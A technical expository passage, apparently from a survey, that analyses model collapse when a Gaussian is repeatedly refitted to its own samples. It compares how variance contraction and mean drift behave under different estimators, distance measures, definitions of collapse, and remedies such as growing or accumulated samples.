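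Ott concludes from the linear growth that the mean does not converge in mean square. The recursion implies that the displacement remaining after generation k is σₖ times an independent copy of D. Since D has infinite variance, the expected squared distance to the final position is infinite at every generation.

The average distance without squaring behaves much better. A t variable with 2 degrees of freedom has an average absolute value of √2, so for large n the average distance between the mean and its final position is about

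√2 σ₀ exp(−k/4n)

which goes to zero. It follows that the present mean is always the correct forecast of the final mean. The fitted variance is a martingale too but has no such property, since its final value is almost surely zero.

### A hundred points and a thousand generations

With n = 100 and k = 1,000, the average squared displacement is 10σ₀², and the root-mean-square displacement is 3.2σ₀. By then, the standard deviation in a typical run has fallen to about 0.006σ₀. The median distance the mean still has to travel is about 0.82 times that, or 0.005σ₀, so a typical run has finished for practical purposes.

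A typical run's mean settles much closer to μ₀ than the root-mean-square displacement suggests. The median displacement is about 0.8σ₀, and only about 9% of runs settle more than 3.2σ₀ away. About two-thirds of the average squared displacement comes from the 1% of runs that settle more than 10σ₀ away, a few of which travel 100σ₀ or more.

After 1,000 steps, a walk with fixed steps of 0.1σ₀ has the same root-mean-square displacement as the refitted Gaussian's mean, 3.2σ₀, but its median displacement is 2.1σ₀. After 10,000 steps, both have a root-mean-square displacement of 10σ₀, but the median displacement has grown to 6.7σ₀ for the fixed-step walk and is still about 0.8σ₀ for the refitted Gaussian.

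In simulations, about one in 10,000 complete runs settles more than 100σ₀ from μ₀, and that run alone adds more than σ₀² to the average squared displacement of a batch of 10,000. Two batches of that size can therefore give noticeably different averages, depending on whether they include a run like this, while their medians will agree closely.

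## In what sense do contraction and wandering happen together?

Under maximum likelihood, each refit on average takes exactly as much variance out of the fitted Gaussian as it adds to the scatter of the means across runs. Call the variance of the fitted Gaussian at a given generation of one run the within-run spread, and the variance of the fitted mean across many independent runs at that generation the between-run spread. Then at every generation

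expected within-run spread + between-run spread = σ₀²

When each refit uses the maximum-likelihood variance, the expected variance within a run shrinks by as much as the variance of the means across runs grows, so their sum stays constant. If the unbiased estimator is used instead, the sum grows without limit, because the means keep spreading while the expected variance within a run no longer shrinks.

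### Why the two spreads add up to σ₀²

The maximum-likelihood variance equals the average square of the sample minus the square of its average. Moving the squared average to the other side gives

μₖ₊₁² + σₖ₊₁² = (X₁² + X₂² + … + Xₙ²)/n

The left side is the second moment of the new Gaussian, which is the expected square of a draw from it. Each Xᵢ comes from the Gaussian with mean μₖ and variance σₖ², so its expected square is μₖ² + σₖ². The expected second moment after refitting therefore equals the current one, so the fitted second moment is a martingale.

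With the origin at μ₀, the second moment μₖ² + σₖ² starts at σ₀², and its average over runs stays there. The fitted mean averages zero, so the average of μₖ² is the variance between runs, and the average of σₖ² is the expected variance within a run. The argument requires only that the fit reproduce the sample's mean and average square, so it doesn't depend on the Gaussian's shape.

In the earlier example with n = 4, the first draws were −0.6, 0.2, 1.1 and 0.5. Their squares average 0.465, which equals the square of the fitted mean plus the fitted variance, 0.3² + 0.375. The second moment fell by more than half from its original value of 1. Other samples raise it, and the average change over all possible samples is zero.

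One can also follow the exchange refit by refit. Maximum likelihood lowers the expected variance by σₖ²/n, and the random step of the mean has variance σₖ²/n. After k generations, σ₀²(1 − 1/n)ᵏ remains within the runs on average and σ₀²(1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵏ) lies between them. For n = 100, in units of σ₀²:

| Generation | Expected within-run spread | Between-run spread | Total | Total with the unbiased estimator |
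|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.096 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.634 | 1 | 2 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1 | 6 |

The spread within a run and the spread between runs are equal after about 69 generations. By generation 500, nearly all the variance is between runs. One draw from each of 10,000 runs at that point gives a sample with about the original mean and variance, although its tails are heavier than a Gaussian's. If all 10,000 draws come from a single run, they typically fall within a few hundredths of σ₀ of one another.

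The balance holds only on average across runs. In a single run, the sum of the fitted variance and the mean's squared distance from μ₀ fluctuates, and it ends at the squared distance between μ₀ and the mean's final value. About 77% of maximum-likelihood runs settle within σ₀ of the original mean, so their sums end below σ₀². The other 23% settle far enough away to bring the average up to σ₀².

The balance also holds from any later generation onward. Suppose a run fitted by maximum likelihood has reached variance σₖ², and imagine many independent continuations from that point. As their fitted variances collapse to zero, their means settle at different values, and the variance of those final means is σₖ². The current fitted variance therefore equals the expected squared distance between the current mean and the final one. Since the expected variance goes to zero, the mean converges in mean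 square, which it does not do under the unbiased estimator.

### The same balance in other models

Turgeman and Tirer found that, with accumulated data, the fitted covariance is too small on average by the covariance of the estimated mean. This is the same balance, applied in every direction. Their proof also uses the second moment about the true mean. It allows any mixture of real and generated points in a new batch, because real points have the correct second moment too. The data scheme only affects how the fixed total is divided between the average fitted covariance and the covariance of the estimated mean.

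*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) gives a more general reason for the martingale, based on exponential families. In these distributions, a few sample averages, the sufficient statistics, contain all the sample's information about the parameters. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters so that the model's expected values of these statistics match the sample's averages. The next sample is drawn from that model, so its averages equal the previous ones in expectation, which makes each average a martingale. For the Gaussian, the statistics are x and x², and their averages are the mean and the second moment.

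A simple example is a set of independent spins, each +1 or −1. If the average spin is m, one spin has variance 1 − m². As m wanders, the expected value of 1 − m² decays exponentially and the average of m² rises by the same amount. Eventually all the spins in a run have the same value. Starting from m = 0, half the runs end with every spin at +1 and half with every spin at −1, so the only remaining variation is between runs. Population geneticists know this balance from gene frequencies in isolated populations.

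The proof by Jangjoo and colleagues that the loop ends in such frozen states assumes bounded statistics, so it covers the spins but not the Gaussian, whose statistics x and x² are unbounded. The martingale alone does not prove contraction either, because the expected total can stay constant without any contraction. Suresh and colleagues face this difficulty for a mixture of two equally weighted Gaussians centred at μ and −μ. They show that μ² + σ² is a martingale and converges in almost every run, but to prove that σ² goes to zero they need a separate bound on the variance, which they prove only for an approximate version of maximum likelihood.

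### What the unbiased estimator changes

The unbiased estimator multiplies the maximum-likelihood variance by n/(n − 1). This keeps the expected within-run variance constant across refits, but the mean still moves at each one. The total variance therefore rises by σ₀²/n per generation and reaches σ₀²(1 + k/n) at generation k.

Borji (2024), in *A Note on Shumailov et al. (2024)*, restates this formula as the variance of a sample point after k generations. The point comes from a randomly chosen run, so this variance should not be confused with the width of the fitted curve. Most of it soon comes from differences between runs. With n = 100 and k = 500, the total is 6σ₀², of which 5σ₀² lies between runs. The remaining σ₀² lies within runs, and most of it comes from a few very wide ones.

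Borji also reports a simulation that starts from a one-dimensional Gaussian, in which the variance of the generated samples grows while their mean stays near the original. The growth comes from refitting with kernel density estimation, so it is not evidence for the formula, although it seems to confirm it. Kernel density estimation places a small Gaussian bump on every data point and samples from the sum of the bumps, which widens the distribution in every round. With a bandwidth (the standard deviation of a bump) of 0.1, each round adds 0.01 to the variance, or 3 over 300 rounds. The variance therefore grows within a single run, whereas repeated Gaussian fitting would eventually shrink it.

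### Holding one parameter fixed

Contraction and wandering can each occur alone, depending on which parameters the loop estimates.

| | Variance held at σ₀² | Variance estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Mean held at μ₀ | Every generation is the original Gaussian | The variance goes to zero around μ₀ |
| Mean estimated | The mean follows a random walk and never settles | The variance goes to zero and the mean settles at a random place |

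In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) use a Gaussian with estimated mean and fixed variance as their first example. This is the walk used for comparison above, whose step scale stays fixed at σ₀/√n. After k generations, the mean's displacement is Gaussian with variance σ₀²k/n.

The fixed-variance walk never settles, but in one dimension almost every run returns to the neighbourhood of μ₀ infinitely many times, at ever longer intervals. The chance of finding the mean within 0.1σ₀ of μ₀ at a given generation still falls to zero. At n = 100, it is about 8% at generation 100 and 0.8% at generation 10,000.

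In three or more dimensions the visits stop, because a random walk whose steps spread in at least three independent directions eventually leaves every bounded region for good. Ott applies this theorem to linear regression, where a model predicts a response as a weighted sum of d inputs plus noise. In each generation, the current model produces responses to n fresh inputs, with Gaussian noise of fixed variance σ², and least squares estimates new weights from these responses. The weights move by independent steps that all have the same distribution. For d ≥ 3 and n > d + 1, their distance from the true weights almost surely goes to infinity.

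The prediction error on fresh data, beyond the unavoidable noise, goes to infinity too. Ott finds that its average after k generations is

kσ²d/(n − d − 1)

With three inputs and 100 points per generation, this comes to about 31σ² after 1,000 generations. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) likewise reports that test error grows linearly when each generation's data replace the previous generation's and the noise variance stays the same. The average grows linearly in any dimension, but divergence in almost every run requires at least three inputs. With one or two, the weights keep returning close to their starting values. A summary table in Ott's thesis lists almost-sure divergence for regression without this restriction, but the theorem behind it requires d ≥ 3.

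The regression weights diverge because the noise stays fixed. Suppose each generation also estimated the noise variance from its residuals, the gaps between responses and predictions, and used the estimate to produce the next responses. With Gaussian noise, the unbiased estimate equals the old noise variance times a chi-squared variable with n − d degrees of freedom, divided by n − d. The Gaussian's fitted variance follows the same recursion, with n − 1 in place of n − d. The noise variance would therefore shrink to zero, and the weights would converge for the same reason the Gaussian's mean does. The Gaussian loop is the special case in which the only input is a constant.

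Xu and colleagues also study the opposite case, where the mean is known and the variance is estimated. Dividing by n then gives an unbiased estimate. They prove that, as k grows, the variance falls below any positive threshold with probability approaching one, while its average squared error, σ₀⁴((1 + 2/n)ᵏ − 1), grows without limit. The mean stays fixed here, so the average error can diverge without any wandering.

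In 10,000 simulated runs with n = 100 and σ₀² = 1, the share with a variance of at most 0.05 rose from roughly 10% at generation 100 to over 70% at generation 500. By then, the largest variance in the batch exceeded 10,000, and the estimated average squared error exceeded 12,000, compared with an exact value of about 20,000 from the formula. A single run with a variance of 10,000 accounts for most of the estimate, and most batches of this size would contain no run with a variance that large.

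### How contraction ends the wandering

Xu and colleagues describe repeated fitting as a random walk in which the sample size determines the length of each step and the estimation procedure determines its direction. When the loop estimates both the mean and the variance, the step length also depends on the current standard deviation σₖ, but the direction does not. As σₖ shrinks, the steps shorten fast enough for the mean to converge.

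The mean settles only by a fixed measure of distance, such as multiples of σ₀. The picture changes if the displacement is measured in current standard deviations. Let

Rₖ = (μₖ − μ₀)/σₖ

One refit adds σₖZ/√n to the displacement and multiplies the standard deviation by √U, where U is the random factor from the variance recursion. Hence

Rₖ₊₁ = (Rₖ + Z/√n)/√U

The added step Z/√n has the same distribution in every generation. Dividing by √U then increases the logarithm of the result's size on average, because log U has a negative mean. In almost every run, the mean converges to a value other than μ₀ while σₖ goes to zero, so |Rₖ| goes to infinity.

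For n = 100 and the unbiased estimator, a typical run has a standard deviation of 0.13σ₀ at generation 400. If its mean is then 0.8σ₀ from μ₀, μ₀ lies about six current standard deviations from the fitted mean. By generation 1,000 this distance is around 130 current standard deviations. The mean has hardly moved in σ₀ units since generation 400, but the fitted Gaussian now practically never produces a value near μ₀. With a fixed variance, Rₖ would typically be between 2 and 3 at generation 1,000. Estimating the variance therefore speeds up the drift from the original, as measured by Rₖ, from growth like √(k/n) to growth roughly like exp(k/2n).

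### Where the wandering has no bound

Xu and colleagues summarise the earlier Gaussian result by saying that the estimated mean can diverge arbitrarily far while the covariance shrinks to zero. This is correct if it means that, for any chosen distance, the mean settles farther away than that in some runs. However, a run in which the variance goes to zero and the mean goes to infinity has probability zero.

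Contraction and wandering happen at the same time, since every refit changes both the variance and the mean. In almost every run, the variance converges to zero and the mean converges to a random position. The mean's squared displacement grows without bound only when averaged over all runs, and only under the unbiased estimator. Under maximum likelihood, that average never exceeds the initial variance σ₀².

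## Does the fitted Gaussian keep moving away from the original?

The answer depends on the measure of distance and on whether one follows a single run or averages over many. Under the Wasserstein distance, which the best-known theorem about the loop uses, the average distance grows forever, but in almost every run the distance settles at a finite value. Under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, both the average and the divergence in almost every run grow without limit. The choice of measure also determines whether the wandering mean or the shrinking variance seems to contribute more to the distance.

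### The Wasserstein distance

The squared Wasserstein-2 distance between two distributions is the smallest average squared distance over which probability has to move to turn one into the other. For two Gaussians on a line, the cheapest method is to shift and rescale. A point z standard deviations from the old mean moves to the point z standard deviations from the new one, so it travels (μₖ − μ₀) + (σₖ − σ₀)z. The average square of this is

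W² = (μₖ − μ₀)² + (σₖ − σ₀)²

The distance can shrink from one refit to the next. In the example with n = 4 and the unbiased estimator, W² fell from 0.18 after the first generation to 0.02 after the second, because both the mean and the standard deviation happened to move back towards their starting values.

Shumailov and colleagues calculated the average of W² by expanding it for large samples. With a constant sample size, their result for generation k is

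average W² ≈ (3/2)σ₀²k/n

Two thirds of this comes from the mean, whose average squared displacement is exactly σ₀²k/n. The remaining third comes from the standard deviation. Expanding its square gives σₖ² − 2σ₀σₖ + σ₀². Under the unbiased estimator σₖ² averages σ₀², and σₖ averages αᵏσ₀, where α is about 1 − 1/(4n). The average of the second part is therefore

2σ₀²(1 − αᵏ)

which is close to σ₀²k/(2n) as long as k is well below n. Later it levels off at 2σ₀², while the mean's part continues to grow. For n = 100, in units of σ₀²:

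| Generation | Mean's part | Standard deviation's part | Average W² | Shumailov and colleagues' expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 1.8 | 11.8 | 15.0 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2.0 | 102 | 150 |

The two-to-one split therefore describes only the early generations. Even then, W² varies widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 1.6σ₀²k/n, slightly more than its average. Shumailov and colleagues' formula for the variance of W² gives values that are too small. For a single refit it gives 1.5σ₀⁴/n², but the mean's part alone has a variance of 2σ₀⁴/n².

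### Two theorems about the same distance

The theorem in Shumailov and colleagues' Nature article assumes original data with non-zero sample variance, a fixed sample size and the unbiased estimators. Under these assumptions, as the number of generations increases, the expected squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the fitted Gaussian and the original distribution goes to infinity, and the fitted variance goes to zero almost surely. The proof of the first result uses only the mean's contribution to the squared distance, which is enough because its expected value goes to infinity.

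The article summarizes the result by saying that the approximation will "diverge arbitrarily far from the original one" and also collapse to zero variance with probability 1. A reader could easily apply "with probability 1" to both claims, but the theorem proves it only for the variance. The article's supplement is clearer because it describes the average distance as growing.

Ott proves that the distance itself converges in almost every run. Since the mean settles and the standard deviation goes to zero, W² approaches

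σ₀² + (μ∞ − μ₀)²

where μ∞ is the final mean. The large-sample distribution of μ∞ gives a median of about 1.67σ₀² for this limit. About 95% of runs end below 19.5σ₀², and about 99% below 99.5σ₀².

Both theorems are correct because the probability that the limit exceeds yσ₀² falls only like 1/y, too slowly for the average to be finite. Ott also proves that the average diverges, and uses this to show that the distance does not converge in mean square.

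The disagreement is over interpretation. Shumailov and colleagues present the diverging average distance as part of collapse. Ott argues that because the distance converges in almost every run, collapse in the sense of a diverging risk is "almost surely averted", and treats the vanishing variance as a separate kind of collapse.

Ott's conclusion is valid for that definition, but a finite Wasserstein distance is weak evidence that a model is still useful. Losing all the variance adds only σ₀² to the squared distance. A Gaussian that has shrunk to a single point at μ₀ can produce only one value, yet it is σ₀ from the original, the same distance as a Gaussian that has kept its full width but whose mean has moved by σ₀.

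The first half of the Nature theorem also depends on the choice of estimator. With maximum likelihood, the expected squared displacement of the mean plus the expected fitted variance equals σ₀² at every generation. The expected W² is therefore 2σ₀² minus 2σ₀ times the expected standard deviation, so it rises towards 2σ₀² and never exceeds it.

### Information loss

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q) compares the densities of two distributions P and Q rather than positions. It is the average, over draws from P, of the logarithm of the ratio of P's density to Q's. It is zero only if the two distributions are equal, and D(P‖Q) generally differs from D(Q‖P).

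Write Pₖ for the Gaussian of generation k. Its divergence from the original is

D(Pₖ‖P₀) = (μₖ − μ₀)²/(2σ₀²) + ½(σₖ²/σ₀² − 1 − log(σₖ²/σ₀²))

The first term comes from the mean and the second from the variance. Under the unbiased estimator, the first term averages exactly k/(2n). In the second, σₖ²/σ₀² averages 1 and cancels the −1, leaving half the average fall in the logarithm of the variance. That logarithm falls by about 1/n per generation on average, so the second term also averages about k/(2n). The total averages about k/n.

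*How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It*, an ICML 2026 paper, also finds that drift of the mean and contraction of the variance contribute equally to the total information loss, and that this loss is twice as fast when the variance is estimated as when it is known. The abstract doesn't specify a divergence, but D(Pₖ‖P₀) gives both results. If the variance is known and stays at σ₀², the variance term is zero and only k/(2n) remains.

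The abstract presents the equal split as resolving a debate. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, had attributed the divergence of the Gaussian example to the wandering mean alone. The two findings are compatible because Schaeffer and colleagues used the average squared Wasserstein distance, in which the variance's contribution stays bounded. They state that this contribution tends to zero. In one dimension it actually tends to σ₀² in almost every run, and its average tends to 2σ₀², but their conclusion requires only that it stay bounded. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, by contrast, contains the logarithm of the variance, which has no lower limit, so a shrinking variance can increase the divergence indefinitely.

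*How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* also proves that no estimator can fundamentally improve on the rate of loss. The two standard estimators fit this result. Under maximum likelihood, the average squared displacement and the average variance again add up to σ₀², and everything in D(Pₖ‖P₀) cancels on average except the logarithm:

average D(Pₖ‖P₀) = −½ × average of log(σₖ²/σ₀²)

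Under maximum likelihood, the logarithm of the variance falls by about 2/n per generation, so the total is again about k/n. The mean and variance contribute equally only in the early generations. The mean's contribution can't exceed ½ on average, so the variance accounts for nearly all later growth.

### The split within a single run

Under the unbiased estimator, the mean's and the variance's parts of D(Pₖ‖P₀) remain equal on average at every generation, but they differ in a typical run. The mean settles, so its part levels off, at a median value of about 1/3. The variance's part grows without bound, roughly like k/(2n) − ½.

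With n = 100 and k = 1,000, the mean's part and the variance's part each average about 5 over runs. The median of the variance's part is about 4.6, so its average is a fair guide to a single run. The median of the mean's part is only about 0.3, roughly a fifteenth of its average. A typical run therefore loses information at about half the average rate, almost entirely because the variance shrinks.

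The abstract calls variance contraction a "silent killer" that operates without an obvious shift in the distribution. D(Pₖ‖P₀) averages over draws from generation k. If Pₖ is narrow and lies near μ₀, each of those draws is an ordinary value under the original, so the contraction is easy to miss. It can be seen only in how little many draws vary.

The opposite direction, D(P₀‖Pₖ), averages over draws from the original and asks how much density the fitted Gaussian assigns to them:

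D(P₀‖Pₖ) = (μₖ − μ₀)²/(2σₖ²) + ½(σ₀²/σₖ² − 1 + log(σₖ²/σ₀²))

In D(P₀‖Pₖ), the squared distance between the means is divided by the current variance, so this term also grows as the variance shrinks, even after the mean has stopped moving. For example, if a run with n = 100 has a standard deviation of 0.0063σ₀ at generation 1,000 and its mean is 0.8σ₀ from μ₀, D(P₀‖Pₖ) is more than 20,000, while D(Pₖ‖P₀) is about 5.

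The recursion also gives the averages for this direction if n is larger than 3. At first, the mean and the variance again contribute about k/(2n) each. For large n and late generations, the mean's contribution approaches ¼exp(2k/n) and the variance's approaches ½exp(2k/n), which is twice as large. The two contributions therefore stay equal throughout the run only for the average of D(Pₖ‖P₀) under the unbiased estimator.

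| Measure, unbiased estimator | Long-run average over runs | Long-run behaviour of a typical run |
|---|---|---|
| W² | Grows like σ₀²k/n | Settles, with a median of about 1.67σ₀² |
| D(Pₖ‖P₀) | Grows like k/n | Grows like k/(2n) |
| D(P₀‖Pₖ) | Grows like ¾exp(2k/n) | Grows roughly like exp(k/n) |

### Which of these is model collapse?

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions in use, some explicit and some implied by the results. Three concern the population risk, which is the expected loss of a model on real data. They define collapse as a catastrophic increase in this risk, any increase, or growth without bound. The other five define it as the variance going to zero, a change in how performance scales with the amount of data, the loss or blending of modes (separate peaks of the distribution), the loss of the tails, or the appearance of data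 the original distribution would not produce.

*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) likewise notes that the field has no general definition of collapse. The definition changed even between the founding papers. In 2023, Shumailov and colleagues described late collapse as a blending of modes that ends in a distribution that barely resembles the original, often with very small variance. The *Nature* version drops the blending of modes, which a single Gaussian could not show because it has only one mode.

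For the Gaussian loop with the unbiased estimator, several of these definitions give opposite answers depending on whether one averages over runs.

| Definition of collapse | Across all runs | Within almost every run |
|---|---|---|
| W² grows without bound | Yes | No |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence grows without bound | Yes | Yes |
| Variance goes to zero | No, the expected variance stays at σ₀² | Yes |
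| The original's tails disappear | No, the pooled draws have heavier tails | Yes, at least one of the two |

The first and third rows show opposite results. Averaged over many runs, the distance from the original diverges and the variance does not shrink, whereas in a single run the variance shrinks and the distance does not diverge.

Under the scaling definition, the answer depends on how long the loop runs. After a fixed number of generations k, the average of W² still falls like 1/n, as it does for a single fit to real data, but it is about k times as large. Once the runs have settled, a larger n no longer lowers this average, because the distribution of the final mean hardly depends on n.

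Data that the original would not produce are harder to define, because a Gaussian has positive density everywhere. But about 9.5% of runs settle more than 3σ₀ from μ₀. After that, almost all the values they produce are also that far from μ₀, and the original produces such values in fewer than 3 of every 1,000 draws.

Part of the dispute comes from the word "population". Schaeffer and colleagues define the population as the real data, so each fitted model has its own risk. But in their Gaussian example, they treat the expected Wasserstein distance over runs as the population risk, which adds a second average. Xu and colleagues use the term in this second sense and object that it describes the average over infinitely many recursive training processes, while actual language-model training may involve only a few.

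If the risk is calculated for a single model, whether it diverges depends on the loss. A standard loss for probabilistic models is the negative logarithm of the density that the model assigns to real data. Its average over real data is a constant plus D(P₀‖Pₖ), which goes to infinity in almost every run. Ott's conclusion that the risk almost surely does not diverge is therefore specific to the Wasserstein distance.

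The same problem affects how researchers interpret experiments. Schaeffer and colleagues describe an experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues in which an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The error measure was the Fréchet Inception Distance, the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between Gaussians fitted to features of real and generated images. Alemohammad and colleagues counted the increase as collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* counted the levelling off as evidence against collapse, because it defines collapse as error that grows without bound. In a typical run of the Gaussian loop, the squared Wasserstein distance also rises and levels off, but by then the fitted distribution has shrunk almost to a single point.

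### One lineage or many

A developer who trains each model on the output of the last has one lineage, which corresponds to one run, so the average over runs describes it poorly. The fitted variance and D(P₀‖Pₖ) are more informative because both show that the current model has lost the range of the original data. Suresh and colleagues define collapse in this way, as a fitted parameter going to zero or to a set that is small compared with the values the estimator could take. The distance of the mean from μ₀ is worth reporting separately, because a narrow Gaussian centered near μ₀ fails differently from one centered far from it.

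With many independent lineages, differences between runs matter too. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) includes them in its definition of collapse, under which the expected squared error of the estimated parameters stays above zero in the long run, whatever the sample sizes. An expected squared distance is appropriate if the harm grows with the square of the distance and adds up across lineages. It is also relevant to a single lineage before it starts, because nobody knows yet whether it will be one of the few that move far from the original.

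Under the unbiased estimator, the median and upper percentiles of W² are more stable than a simulated average, and they distinguish typical outcomes from rare extreme ones. If users draw on the lineages' combined output, it is best to report the within-run and between-run spreads separately, since their total does not show how varied each model's output is.

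## What happens with larger samples, accumulated data, fresh real data or a corrected variance?

The loop described so far fits each generation to n points from the newest Gaussian and discards all earlier data. If the samples grow fast enough, or if each fit uses all the points drawn so far, the variance settles at a positive value and the mean stays fairly close to μ₀. Adding fresh data from the original Gaussian in every generation also pulls the mean back towards μ₀ each time. Multiplying each fitted variance by a constant is the least reliable remedy. The variance still collapses if the constant is too small and grows without bound if it is too large, and at the value in between neither the variance nor the mean ever settles.

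### Growing samples

Suppose generation k draws nₖ points. The earlier results carry over with nₖ in place of n, so the logarithm of the variance falls by about 1/nₖ per refit on average, and the mean's step has a variance of σ²/nₖ. The outcome therefore depends on the sum

Sₖ = 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … + 1/nₖ

With a constant sample size, Sₖ is k/n. When samples are large, a loop with a growing sample size goes through the same stages as the ordinary loop, but more slowly, and Sₖ measures its progress. The typical variance is about σ₀²exp(−Sₖ), and under the unbiased estimator the mean's average squared displacement is exactly σ₀²Sₖ.

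Ott proves that if Sₖ grows without limit, the variance goes to zero in almost every run. The proof extends the logarithmic argument for constant sample sizes by using a law of large numbers for unequal terms. The logarithm of the variance falls by more than Sₖ on average, while its random scatter grows only like the square root of Sₖ.

If Sₖ stays finite, the variance does not collapse. The average of the squared variance is σ₀⁴ times the product of the factors 1 + 2/(nₖ − 1), and this product stays finite when the sum does. The fitted variance then converges in mean square, unlike in an ordinary unbiased loop, and its limit has average σ₀². Since this average is positive, the limit cannot be zero in almost every run. The result is stronger in one dimension, where the variance converges to a positive value in almost every run because the total drift and total scatter of its logarithm are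 both finite.

Linear growth is not enough, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. But it grows very slowly, as the following schedules show. They all start with 100 points.

| Sample size in generation k | Typical variance after 1,000 generations | Typical variance in the long run | Root-mean-square displacement of the mean after 1,000 generations | The same in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
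| 100 | 0.00004σ₀² | 0 | 3.2σ₀ | No limit |
| 100k | 0.93σ₀² | 0 | 0.27σ₀ | No limit |
| 100k^1.1 | 0.95σ₀² | 0.90σ₀² | 0.24σ₀ | 0.33σ₀ |
| 100k² | 0.98σ₀² | 0.98σ₀² | 0.13σ₀ | 0.13σ₀ |

After 1,000 generations, the variance has fallen by 7% under the linear schedule and by 5% under the schedule with exponent 1.1. Of the two, only the linear schedule leads to collapse in theory, but a typical run under it needs about 10³⁰ generations to lose half its variance.

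Ott simulated four sample-size schedules in five dimensions, with 500 runs of 2,000 generations each. The sample size in generation i was 20, 20 + log i, 20 + i or 20 + i log i, rounded down. The trace of the covariance matrix, which is the sum of the variances along the coordinate axes, started at 1, and Ott recorded how many runs had fallen below 0.05 or 0.01. Under the constant and logarithmic schedules, nearly all runs ended below these thresholds. Under the linear schedule, the share of runs below them rose more slowly, and under the i log i schedule it stayed near zero.

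These results fit the sums, which reach about 100, 77, 4.6 and 1.4 after 2,000 generations. The last schedule's sum, of 1/(i log i), diverges roughly like log log i, although Ott treats it as finite. By Ott's own theorem, the variance therefore collapses under this schedule too, but the sum would need more than 10⁸⁰ generations to reach the value that the linear schedule reached in 2,000. Growth as any power of i above 1 prevents collapse, but i log i also grows faster than linearly and does not, so Ott's summary that superlinear growth prevents collapse is slightly too broad.

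Xu and colleagues find the same boundary for a broad class of unbiased estimators. The estimate stays near the truth when sample sizes grow in proportion to k^(1+s), for any s above zero. They tested an exponent of 1.1 over 2,000 generations, starting from 100 real points, for the mean of a Gaussian with known variance, the rate of an exponential distribution and the scale of a gamma distribution. They report that the average squared errors level off with this growth but diverge with a constant sample size.

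One can check this by hand for the Gaussian mean. With variance 1, the average squared error after 2,000 generations is 0.069, compared with 20 under the constant schedule. Its limit is 0.116, so the curve that looks flat on such a plot has risen only about 60% of the way. The scheme draws about 400 million points over the 2,000 generations, while the constant schedule draws 200,000.

### Why bias calls for faster growth

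Errors that always point the same way add up faster than random errors, which partly cancel from one generation to the next. Xu and colleagues show this with an artificial estimator that adds 1/√n to the sample mean each time. The total shift is then the sum of 1/√nₖ instead of the square root of the sum of 1/nₖ. If nₖ grows like a power of k, the exponent has to exceed 2, not just 1, for the total shift to stay finite.

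They also compare two estimators with the same average squared error in each generation. One averages 100 points, and the other averages 200 points and adds 1/√200 to the result. After 100 generations, the first estimate, which is unbiased, has a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, while the second, which is biased, has shifted by about 7.

In general, if the bias shrinks like n^(−ρ) with ρ below 1, the exponent must exceed 1/ρ. Maximum likelihood underestimates the variance by a fraction 1/n, so ρ = 1 and the condition on the sample sizes doesn't change. The typical variance does fall faster, like exp(−2Sₖ) instead of exp(−Sₖ).

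A good schedule limits the damage but is unlikely to improve on the first fit. For the Gaussian mean with known variance, Xu and colleagues calculate the probability that a later estimate is closer to the truth than the estimate from the real data. In one dimension their formula reduces to

(1/π) arctan(2/√v)

where v is the sum of n/nₖ over all the refits to synthetic data, and n is the size of the real sample. After nine such refits with constant samples, v is 9 and the probability is 19%. If every synthetic sample is twice as large as the one before, v never exceeds 1, and the probability never drops below 35%. No schedule can raise it above one half.

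### Accumulated data

Another option is to keep the old samples rather than draw ever larger ones. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares replacing the data in each generation with adding M new points to a pool and fitting the next Gaussian to the whole pool. In its Gaussian experiments, the covariance stabilises quickly when data accumulate, and the mean's squared error levels off.

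To see why, consider generation k, when the pool holds kM points and the newest batch makes up 1/k of it. The average of that batch differs from the current mean by a random amount with variance σ²/M. The pooled mean moves by only 1/k of this difference, so the variance of its step is

σ²/(Mk²)

A loop that replaces its data each generation would need Mk² points in generation k to make its steps this small. Accumulating data makes the steps equally small with a pool that grows only linearly, because the older points limit how far new ones can move the estimate. The sum of 1/(Mk²) over all generations converges to π²/(6M).

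For maximum likelihood there is an exact formula. Generation k multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(Mk²), and an infinite product that Euler discovered gives the long-run result:

expected final variance = σ₀² sin(x)/x, with x = π/√M

The expected within-run spread and the between-run spread still add up to σ₀², so the mean's average squared displacement approaches σ₀²(1 − sin(x)/x). Kazdan and colleagues give both limits for one dimension. Ott extends the analysis to any number of dimensions and proves that the mean and covariance converge in almost every run, with a positive probability that the covariance does not shrink to zero. Ott also proves that the mean's average squared displacement is at most π²/(6M) times the original variance.

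| New points per generation, M | Expected final variance | Root-mean-square final displacement of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64σ₀² | 0.60σ₀ |
| 10 | 0.84σ₀² | 0.40σ₀ |
| 100 | 0.984σ₀² | 0.13σ₀ |
| 10,000 | 0.9998σ₀² | 0.013σ₀ |

With 100 new points per generation, the expected loss of variance over an endless run is 1.6%, and the mean ends about 0.13σ₀ from where it started. The first fit, which uses only real data, accounts for about 61% of the mean's final average squared displacement, and no later choice of scheme can undo it. The synthetic generations together add the remaining 39%.

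The choice of divisor matters little here. In their experiments, Kazdan and colleagues divide the pooled sum of squares by the number of points minus one, whereas the sine formula applies to the maximum-likelihood estimate. With the smaller divisor, the expected loss at M = 100 is about 0.65%. Some loss remains because the batches in the pool have slightly different means, and the divisor corrects only for a single shared mean. In any one run, chance has a larger effect than either divisor, and the final variance typically differs from σ₀² by about 18% in either direction.

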